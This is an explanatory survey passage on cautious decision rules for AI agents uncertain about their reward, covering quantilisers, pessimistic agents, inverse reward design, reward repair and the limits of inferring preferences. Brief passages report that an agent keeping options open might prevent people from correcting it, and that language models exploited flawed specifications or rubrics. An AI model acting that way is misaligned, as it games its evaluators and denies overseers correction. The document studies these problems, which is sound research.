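(1 − γ) E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ) ]

The first term is the average reward the agent collects while it waits. POWER(s) measures how well the agent could do from state s onwards if it were told the true reward there, averaged over the candidate rewards and scaled to a single step. An agent that expects to wait a very long time can do no better than maximise the average reward. If every state has the same average reward, the agent should consider only its options.

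The calculation is simplest when the person has a fixed chance p of speaking at each step. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent should then act as if it had this known reward, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ:

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p E[V*_R(s)]

V*_R(s) is the best value achievable from s when R is the true reward and the agent knows it.

Suppose the box's payoffs recur daily with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and each day that begins with the box gone is worth 10 under Clear and −8 under Keep. Recycling is irreversible, so once the box is gone, all later days together are worth 100 under Clear and −80 under Keep, an average of 10. If the box is still in the hall when the owner speaks, the robot can recycle it under Clear, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, or leave it under Keep, which is worth 0, for an average of 45.

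| Daily chance that the owner speaks | R′ with the box in the hall | R′ with the box gone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45 | 1.09 | Recycle now |
| 2.8% (1 in 36) | 1.25 | 1.25 | Either |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.9 | Wait |

If the owner will probably speak within a few weeks, the robot should leave the clutter where it is. If the robot could instead carry the box to the garage and freely bring it back, it should move the box at once, whatever the value of p, because it would earn the average reward in the meantime and lose nothing it could not recover. An agent that wants to keep its options open therefore has reason to hold back only from steps that are hard to undo.

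Until the owner speaks, the uncertain robot again behaves like one with a known reward, R′, but R′ would be hard to write by hand. R′ depends on what the robot can still achieve from each state under every candidate reward, so it would be different in a house where the robot could get magazines back from the recycling.

Turner and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation for side-effect penalties, which discourage an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. They tested one such penalty, attainable utility preservation, in two small grid worlds. This penalty lowers an agent's reward for any action that changes how well it could pursue a set of 20 randomly generated goals. In one world, the agent irreversibly pushes a crate into a corner if it takes the quickest route to the target. In the other, it can bump into a person walking back and forth. They revealed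 the true reward after ten of the twenty steps and repeated the test with 1,000 random reward functions.

In the crate world, the penalised agent did better than an ordinary one on 780 of them. In the other world it did better on only 493, and Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why. When the true reward included a charge for the side effect, the penalised agent did far better in both worlds, as expected of a method designed for such cases. When Turner and colleagues reversed the sign of that reward, the penalised agent did only slightly worse than the ordinary one.

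The theorem assumes that the agent cannot affect when or whether the person speaks. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing its environment with people might keep its options open by preventing them from correcting it, or might move too far for anyone to reach it. They add that the distribution over candidate rewards is hard to specify.

### Caution without learning

An agent that will never learn more can still be cautious if it stops maximising the average reward across the candidates. The best-known alternative is to choose the action whose worst result across the candidates is best. Recycling the box could bring −8 and leaving it brings 0, so a robot that follows this rule leaves it. It won't ask either, because if the answer were Keep, it would leave the box and end up with −c instead of 0.

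The worst-case rule guarantees that the agent gets at least the value it calculated, as long as the true reward is among the candidates. But the rule ignores most of the information in the probabilities, so the robot would leave the box even if Keep had a probability of one in a million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning to keep a simulated robot off terrain that its designer had not foreseen, and they note that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

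The worst-case rule also depends on where each candidate's zero lies. If we subtract 10 from every value under Clear and add 8 to every value under Keep, preferences between actions stay the same under each candidate, and an averaging agent acts as before. But recycling is now worth 0 under both, while leaving is worth −10 under Clear and 8 under Keep, so the worst-case robot recycles the box. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "Rewards need a reference point." They consider several, including the agent's starting state, which makes a very unsure agent inclined to stay put.

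One could also compare each action with the best available under the same candidate reward. Recycling the box falls short by 0 under the first candidate and 8 under the second, while leaving it falls short by 10 and 0. A robot that minimises its worst shortfall recycles the box, but it would give up as much as 8 in reward to ask first.

In a longer plan, the agent can find the worst case once for the whole plan or separately at each step. Suppose the robot finds a second box, and removing it is worth −8 under Clear and 10 under Keep. Removing both boxes is worth 2 under either candidate reward, so a robot that takes the minimum over the whole plan removes both. A robot that takes the minimum at each step counts −8 twice and removes neither, although no candidate reward gives a total of −16.

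Other rules give bad results extra weight but still consider the rest. An agent can subtract a multiple of the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, from the mean reward. For recycling the variance is 81, so a penalty of 0.02 per unit gives 1 − 1.62 = −0.62, and the robot leaves the box. This rule penalizes results above the mean as much as results equally far below it. If some other action were worth 200 under Clear and 1 under Keep, it would beat leaving the box under both candidates, but its score after the penalty would be about −98 and the robot would refuse it.

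Conditional value at risk avoids this fault by averaging only the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 80%. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers it as an alternative to expected return. In the box example, the robot recycles only if the average covers more than the worst 90% of cases, because a smaller share leaves out too much of the good outcome.

An agent may also value each extra gain less than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to treat money and other resources this way, so that they would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its main argument is about systems with bad goals, which might then choose a modest, reliable payment over a small chance of a successful rebellion. In a later exchange with readers, Forethought noted that such an agent still maximises an expectation. Good's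 theorem therefore applies to it. A robot that gives losses one and a half times the weight of gains would value recycling at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 and leave the box, but it would be willing to ask.

| Rule | Choice if it cannot ask | Most it would pay to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Recycle | 4 |
| Worst case | Leave | nothing |
| Smallest worst shortfall | Recycle | 8 |
| Average minus 0.02 × variance | Leave | 4.5 |
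| Average of the worst 80% | Leave | 3.75 |
| Average, with losses counted 1.5 times | Leave | 4 |

Some cautious agents would even turn down free information. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, which are represented by a range of probabilities or values instead of a single one. For example, suppose the robot is sure that Clear and Keep are equally likely, and judges each action by its lowest expected value across the probabilities it considers possible. Recycling has an expected value of 1. A housemate has left a note about the owner's wishes, but the robot has no idea how often this housemate tells the truth. After reading the note, whatever its contents, the robot would consider any probability of Clear from 0 to 1 possible. The lowest expected value of recycling would then be −8, so the robot would leave the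 box and get 0. If it can foresee this, it prefers not to read the note.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that applies the worst-case rule only to world-models it considers likely enough. Each world-model predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. If the robot treats Clear and Keep as two world-models and becomes 97% sure of Clear, it ignores Keep and recycles the box when β is 0.95, but when β is 0.99 it still has to consider Keep, so it leaves the box.

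The agent also has a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action for it. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. The agent lets the mentor choose if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

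Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of consulting the mentor falls towards zero. Their safety theorem is about any event E that has never happened before and that is not too complex for the agent's models to detect. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time. Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and c depends on how complicated E is.

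The proof considers a world-model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model predicts as well as the true one, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set the agent considers, and any plan that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan or calls the mentor, even if nobody has told it what E is or that E is bad.

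For the same reason, the theorem also applies to unprecedented good events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do anything of a kind its models can recognise, even if it would be good. It can still improve on its mentor using familiar actions. In one example, choosing heads earns a reward of 1 and choosing tails earns a half. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. The theorem does not protect against a harm that has already happened once.

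The required pessimism can also be extreme. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the probability of the true model. Their agent is an idealisation that could run only with very simple models, and its performance guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which pure worst-case learning did more harm than good.

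### Quantilisers

A quantiliser does not change the reward function but limits how far the agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The designer supplies a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what remains. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser that can choose any action in the distribution.

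No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Write D(a) for an action's probability there and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser. For any cost that is never negative:

E[cost under Q] = Σ Q(a) cost(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) cost(a) = E[cost under D] / q

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantiliser has an expected cost of at most ten times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most a hundred times. This holds even for costs that nobody has thought of. If people cause a certain disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantiliser trained on their behaviour will cause it at most once in 1,000, whereas a maximiser might cause it every time.

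Suppose human housekeepers would recycle the box of magazines 20% of the time and otherwise leave it. A robot with q = 0.5 that ranks recycling above leaving chooses from the top-ranked half of what the housekeepers would do. Recycling takes up 20 percentage points of that half and leaving takes up the other 30, so the robot recycles 40% of the time. If the owner wanted to keep the magazines, the expected loss doubles from 1.6 to 3.2, the most the bound allows. With q = 0.1, the robot always recycles.

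The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true reward into the part the designer stated and the part the designer omitted. If the omitted part can only lower the reward, and averages at least −k across the demonstrations, the quantiliser's expected true reward is at least its expected stated reward minus k/q. No other rule can guarantee more while keeping every action's probability within the same multiple of its probability under the base distribution.

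This changes if the omitted part can also be very good. The demonstrations might then include very harmful actions that are offset on average by very beneficial ones, and the quantiliser might select only the harmful ones. If neither the possible harm nor the possible benefit is limited, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. If the harm is limited but the benefit is not, either imitating or fully optimising gives a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

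Carey also ran experiments in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading stated reward. In one, the stated reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and a full optimiser leaned over and fell. Quantilisers beat the optimiser on the true reward in all three tasks. Only the strictest quantiliser in the hopping task (q = 0.01) clearly beat plain imitation, and in the other two tasks quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained systems only approximated a quantiliser, so the theorem did not strictly cover them.

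MIRI reports that quantilisers behave poorly when they make a series of choices. The bound can multiply with each choice. If a disaster takes ten unusual steps in a row, and people would take all ten once in a trillion attempts, a robot that applies q = 0.1 separately at each step could take them once in a hundred attempts.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how to choose q. Lowering q seems to improve performance up to a point, after which the agent may suddenly fail. *Embedded Agency* also argues that a quantiliser has no particular reason to preserve its rule when it modifies itself or builds another agent. MIRI suggests that a quantiliser would avoid building a maximiser if doing so were bizarre under the base distribution. That may hold for a distribution drawn from housekeepers, but it is less likely for one drawn from programmers, who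 routinely write optimisers.

In its 2026 exchange with readers, Forethought said that how to train a quantiliser was an open problem. Carey's method was to copy the demonstrations that scored highest on the stated reward. This requires many demonstrations of the task, and the hopping robot alone needed 3,835.

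## Can an agent infer what its designer meant from the reward it was given?

Most of the cautious rules above need a set of candidate rewards and a probability for each. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, infers them from the reward function the designer wrote. It treats that function as evidence about the true reward, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

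"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths and off the grass where it can. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered, and her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into it. But a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps, so her choice of function is no evidence of how she values lava.

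### How a designer picks a proxy

The method needs a model of how designers choose which reward to write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the better a proxy reward's results in the training setting, as measured by the true reward, the more likely a designer is to write it.

Describe a route by its features φ, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and a reward function by its weights w, one for each feature. The route's reward, written w·φ, is the sum of each feature times its weight. Let φ(w̃) be the features of the robot's expected behaviour when it follows the proxy w̃ in the training setting M. Then:

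P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

The proxy determines how the robot behaves, and the true weights w determine how good that behaviour is. β represents the designer's competence. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and as β grows the choice concentrates on the proxies with the best true results. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v)) over every proxy v the designer could have written, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

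Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over true rewards:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

### A training map without lava

Suppose the robot can cross the training map over six squares of dirt or three squares of grass. A dirt square is worth −1 under every candidate reward. A grass square is worth −4 or −1, and a lava square is worth −10, 0 or +10, which gives six candidates, all equally likely at first. The designer can write any of the six as the proxy, the robot takes the best route under it, and β is 0.5. The designer writes −4 for grass and 0 for lava.

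This proxy sends the robot along the dirt. If grass is truly worth −4, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. Three of the six possible proxies lead to each route, so the probability of this particular proxy is

e^(−3) / (3e^(−3) + 3e^(−6)) ≈ 0.32

If grass is truly worth −1, the grass route is worth −3, and the same calculation gives about 0.06. The lava weight appears in neither sum, because neither route crosses lava. The posterior probabilities are roughly:

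| | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −4 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Grass −1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The robot is now 84% sure that grass is worth −4, but it has learned nothing about lava. The lava weight of 0 that the designer wrote is no more probable than −10 or +10. Assuming a more competent designer, with β = 1, raises the 84% to 95% but leaves the probability of each lava weight at one third.

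After deployment, the robot can go round some lava over eight dirt squares or take a shortcut over three dirt squares and one lava square. Going round is worth −8 under every candidate reward, while the shortcut is worth −13, −3 or 7. A robot that takes the proxy literally crosses the lava. One that plans on the average reward also crosses, because the average lava weight is 0. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because −8 is better than −13.

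Inference alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Dylan Hadfield-Menell accepted this in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk. As far as the robot knows, he said, the strange terrain could be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the target. He defended worst-case planning as a simple way to build in the belief that unforeseen things are more often catastrophic than wonderful. A designer could instead put this belief into the prior, by making the worst candidate reward for lava so bad that the averaging robot would also avoid it. Either way, the caution comes from a judgement that somebody added to the written reward.

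The same contrast appears when the uncertainty comes from watching an expert. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a small grid world where the shortest path to the goal crossed a tile with an unknown reward. When the agent planned on the mean reward, crossing the tile was worth 8.0 and going round it 5.2, so the agent crossed. When it planned on the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the agent went round.

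### The normalising constant

We can usually drop a factor from Bayes' rule if it is the same for every hypothesis, but Z(w) differs between candidates, so we have to keep it. Without it, a candidate that adds 100 to the value of every route would look far more probable than the rest, because it raises the value of the designer's choice. Since it raises the value of every alternative by the same amount, dividing by Z(w) cancels the 100.

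In the example, Z(w) has six terms. If weights can take any value, there are infinitely many possible proxies, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each term to find out how it would behave under that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

One method is to sample a limited number of proxies, plan with each, and add up the results. Including the candidate true reward among the proxies helped.

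The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes ξ:

Z(w) ≈ ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β

This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The robot works out how it would act in the training setting under the proxy, then infers what a person wanted as if it had watched them act this way β times. The more competent the robot assumes the designer to be, the larger β is.

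### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning against a robot that followed the proxy literally, measuring the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava square.

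In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but had never seen the lava indicator switched on. In the reward-hacking condition, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its proxy reward literally might head for the lava if the proxy relied on the first sensor and the lava was closer than the real target. The cautious robot inferred that a proxy relying on the other sensor would have worked just as well in training, so it chose a target on which both sensors agreed. The method reliably kept the robot away from lava in both conditions.

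The other two conditions replaced the indicators with readings over 50 sensor dimensions, distributed differently for each terrain. The simulated designer wanted to give a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample readings, and the results were much like those with indicators. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains and attached the rewards to its output. All the robots did worse in this version. The classifier had to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target, and there was a good chance it would label at least one as the target.

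These results show that the inference can work without anyone specifying the danger. But the test environment was easy: lava covered only one square in twenty, and the robot could usually find a familiar route around it. The experimenters also chose the proxies themselves or drew them at random, so the experiments did not test whether real designers choose proxies as the model assumes.

### Worst case compared with what?

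As with the magazines, worst-case planning depends on where each candidate reward has its zero, which inverse reward design cannot determine. In the example, adding 15 to the value of every route under the candidates that put lava at −10 doesn't change the posterior, because Z(w) cancels the 15. But the shortcut is now worth 2, −3 or 7, and going round is worth 7, −8 or −8. The shortcut has the better worst case, −3 rather than −8, so the robot drives into the lava.

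Hadfield-Menell ran into something like this in practice. He told AXRP that his first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed" and that he took a long time to see why. His sampling procedure had left an arbitrary constant in each candidate reward, and these constants affected which candidate counted as the worst more than the rewards themselves did.

The remedy is to choose a reference point on which all candidates must agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

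- the robot's starting state
- the robot's behaviour in training, which makes an unsure robot look for something similar to do
- a measure of the total reward available across all routes

In the example, the training behaviour was a walk over six squares of dirt. If the robot subtracts that walk's value under each candidate, the 15 disappears and the worst cases are −7 for the shortcut and −2 for going round. This reference point also did best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the right choice of reference point to vary.

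They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was much more reliable than taking it once for the whole route. The robot has only a limited sample of candidate rewards. When it takes the minimum at each step, one candidate can give lava a low reward and a different one can do the same for some other terrain. Taking the minimum over the whole route requires a single candidate that gives low rewards to all of these terrains.

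Hadfield-Menell concluded from this that designers who want a robot to act differently when it is unsure have to specify how, because the robot can't work that out from rewards it is unsure about.

### What the inference takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits. Their rewards are weighted sums of features, and the method can work only if the prior includes something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants. The inference requires planning, which is slow and would be slower in complex environments. They model the designer's mistakes as random and independent, but real designers may be biased in the same direction every time. Finally, a robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.

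The robot must also know the training setting. A company that tests household robots in mock living rooms has a record of that setting. If the designer only imagined the setting, the robot has to guess it, much as an employee interprets an instruction by considering what circumstances the boss had in mind. Hadfield-Menell noted on AXRP that designers also choose test environments to communicate what matters to them, and the model leaves out this evidence.

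Above all, inverse reward design depends on the proxy having worked in training. In the traffic simulation described earlier, a proxy for high average speed led a car to block a slip road in the same environment the designers wrote it for. Inverse reward design would treat that behavior as evidence for rewards under which blocking the road is good.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that there may be no single true reward to infer if the designer misunderstands the world. They imagine an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A designer who confuses the switches will reward pressing the wrong one. Any reward function that produced the right result would look wrong to the designer, who would expect it to lead to the unsafe state. They conclude that the agent should infer the outcomes the designer expected rather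 than a reward function. However, their example depends on rewarding the press, because a reward for being in the safe state would be right whichever switch led there.

They also tested a simplified version of inverse reward design in five kinds of grid world where the designer was mistaken about the layout. Its policies violated between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations on average. Their own method, which asked whether particular states mattered, violated none and needed between about 1 and 14 questions on average, but it was told exactly what the designer believed about the world. The simplified version left out the posterior and the worst-case planning, so the test shows little about how the original inverse reward design would have done.

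### Asking the designer to compare

An agent can learn from a single proxy reward only which behaviour the designer thinks best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights for price and stopovers until the program picks the best flight in training, a nonstop one for $7. The program has never wrongly picked an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys one.

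The method asks Alice to choose between a few reward functions at a time. In the example, it offers two that ignore stopovers, one that would lead the program to buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but she chooses the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Enough pairwise comparisons would reveal a perfectly consistent designer's complete ranking of the proxies, whereas a single choice from the full set reveals only the top one. Small sets also make Z(w) easy to compute, because it has only one term per option.

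The program picks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight shopping and a navigation task, using simulated answers and up to a million candidate rewards. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better choices in new environments than the original method did. Choosing the most informative questions helped further and often recovered the true reward completely. In a variant, the program fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set one or a few of the others. This worked even when the true reward contained hundreds of interactions between features that the questions never mentioned. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that no question about a training map without lava can reveal the value of lava.

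In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let the machine propose new environments instead. Designers normally revise a reward function each time they find a case where it fails. He and Dragan's program treats future revisions as evidence about the intended reward, and searches for the environment where the next revision would reduce its uncertainty most. They tested it on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane, first with simulated designers and then with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts' reward functions led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when the program chose the scenes than when the scenes were random or conspicuously difficult. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, including an almost empty road with two other vehicles where the car crashed.

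This could solve the lava problem if the program can generate a map with lava in it. According to He and Dragan, their method works best when the environments available in development cover everything the robot will meet later. Someone therefore still has to think of lava or build a simulator that can generate it.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, collects environments the robot meets in use, asks a person about them in batches, and has the robot plan cautiously in the meantime. In simulated grid worlds, the method found the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. When it asked about only a single environment, it came close after about 50 answers but never identified the reward exactly. When each new batch introduced unfamiliar features, the batch method needed about 40 answers. The cautious robot sometimes ignored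 its goal and stayed near the start, a fault Liampas calls "blindness to success". The person also had to answer each question separately for every environment. When Liampas asked for one overall answer per batch, the probabilities never converged on a single reward.

### Instructions, rubrics and repaired rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually implies that not all of them are, because otherwise they would have said "all". *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea directly to language, modeling a speaker who chooses words to influence what the listener does next. In simulations, speakers thinking about one known situation mostly gave instructions, while those thinking about unknown future situations described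 what was valuable. The listener in this model infers both what the speaker values and how far ahead the speaker was thinking, so it has to work out context that Alice's robot was given.

More recent work on robots and language models still treats a written objective as imperfect evidence of what the designer meant, but mostly doesn't use a posterior over true rewards. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that the available methods of Bayesian inference were not good enough to track uncertainty about objectives in truly advanced systems.

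Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy reward and add a learned correction. They don't use a distribution over rewards, because people find it hard to supply a prior, and they don't assume that the proxy worked in training. They train a policy on the current reward, show its behaviour beside that of a reference policy, and ask which is better. When the answer contradicts the proxy, their method favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising the reward for the other.

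They tested the method with simulated answers on a grid world and on simulations of a pandemic, blood-glucose control and traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four. But in the glucose task, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made the results worse. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) takes a similar approach in robotics, where the starting reward can come from a person, a language model or demonstrations.

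*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is closer to worst-case planning. It trains a policy against the set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. Unlike inverse reward design, it does not use the training setting to work out which of them the designer might have meant.

With language models, the proxy is often a written specification or a rubric (a list of criteria for scoring answers). In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) gave models flawed specifications for creative writing and coding tasks, and the models exploited the flaws in 50–70% of cases. When each model then criticised its own answer, rewrote the specification to close the loophole, and answered again, exploitation fell by more than 90%. However, the model produces a single corrected specification, so if it misreads the user's intention, no uncertainty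 remains to make it cautious.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a rubric in Bayesian terms, as one guess at the criteria its author intended. A model can then satisfy the wording without meeting the intended criteria, for example by stating that it has ensured safety when it has done nothing to ensure it. The survey suggests training against several plausible versions of a rubric at once, so that exploiting a loophole in one wording would not earn reward under the others.

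## Can any evidence tell an agent what its true reward is?

Inverse reward design can infer anything about the true reward only by assuming that the designer's proxy reward worked in training. An agent that learns from people's actions, their answers or a stream of scores must also assume something about how that evidence relates to what people want. The evidence cannot confirm that assumption, and a wrong assumption can lead the agent to a reward far from the true one.

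### Separating goals from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning relies on people's behaviour, but people make mistakes, so their actions depend on how they choose as well as on what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore describes a person by a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors.

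Suppose the filing robot's owner takes papers out whenever they are in the drawer and leaves them alone whenever they are on the desk. Even if the robot knows this policy perfectly, at least three pairs fit it:

| Planner | Reward for what the owner does | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
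| Indifferent: acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

All three pairs predict the same action in every situation, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching the owner for longer. It would copy the owner if it adopted the rational owner's reward function, and do the opposite if it adopted the anti-rational owner's. Any other reward function fits the owner's behaviour just as well when paired with the indifferent planner, so the behaviour rules out none of them.

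Bayesian updating also depends on the choice of planner. When the owner spread the filed papers over the desk again, the robot's probability for Tidy fell from 0.7 to 0.23, because it thought this action was 10% likely under Tidy and 80% likely under Leave. If the owner is anti-rational, the two percentages are swapped, and the probability of Tidy rises to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.03) ≈ 0.95. If the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to be rational or anti-rational, the action has a probability of 0.45 under both candidates, so the probability of Tidy stays at 0.7.

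An agent that can't rule out any reward function also can't find a policy that is safe under all of them. A policy's regret is the difference between the best achievable value and the policy's own value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the greatest possible regret. To see why, suppose policies are worth between −10 and 10 under a reward function R. A policy worth v has a regret of 10 − v under R and 10 + v under −R. These add up to 20, which is the greatest possible regret, so at least one is 10 or more.

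### Why simplicity does not help

An anti-rational owner seems far-fetched, and scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue as follows:

1. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy. This takes one short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
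2. Short instructions also turn the policy into each pair in the table. To get the rational pair, for example, a program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, then picks the action with the highest reward.
3. The three pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

A realistic account of a person would probably need a longer program, because it would have to specify how much each bias affects each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about program length as a conjecture. The other steps of their argument hold for any programming language with short basic instructions.

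Even if the robot found the realistic account, one more short instruction would reverse the signs of the planner and the reward. The reversed account describes someone who wants the opposite of what the real person wants and consistently fails to get it, and it is about as simple as the realistic one.

One of their examples shows that the problem can arise without irrationality. Alice has a very strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he holds the winning cards. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

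Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, but they would first have to know what each part of it represented. We could also watch her when she knew Bob's hand, but we would still be assuming that she generally acts to get what she wants.

### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to build in normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude the anti-rational owner, but the robot could not work out from this assumption alone which of an ordinary owner's actions were mistakes.

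A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people are more likely to choose better actions and their errors are random. This assumption can fail badly when errors are systematic. Suppose the robot believes that on any evening, an owner who wants a tidy desk has a 10% chance of leaving papers out, and an owner who wants the papers left alone has an 80% chance. If it sees papers left out five evenings in a row and treats each evening as independent, its probability for Leave rises from 30% to more than 99.99%. An owner who wants a tidy desk but always puts off the filing would produce the same evidence.

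Some methods therefore infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards. Another method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent that makes systematic errors. These methods still make assumptions about people, but they infer more from the data.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Even a robot that knows exactly how its owner chooses may find that several reward functions fit. This often does no harm. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test. Let f(R) be the data that people would produce if R were the true reward, and g(R) be whatever the agent needs to work out from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

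f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

One harmless ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

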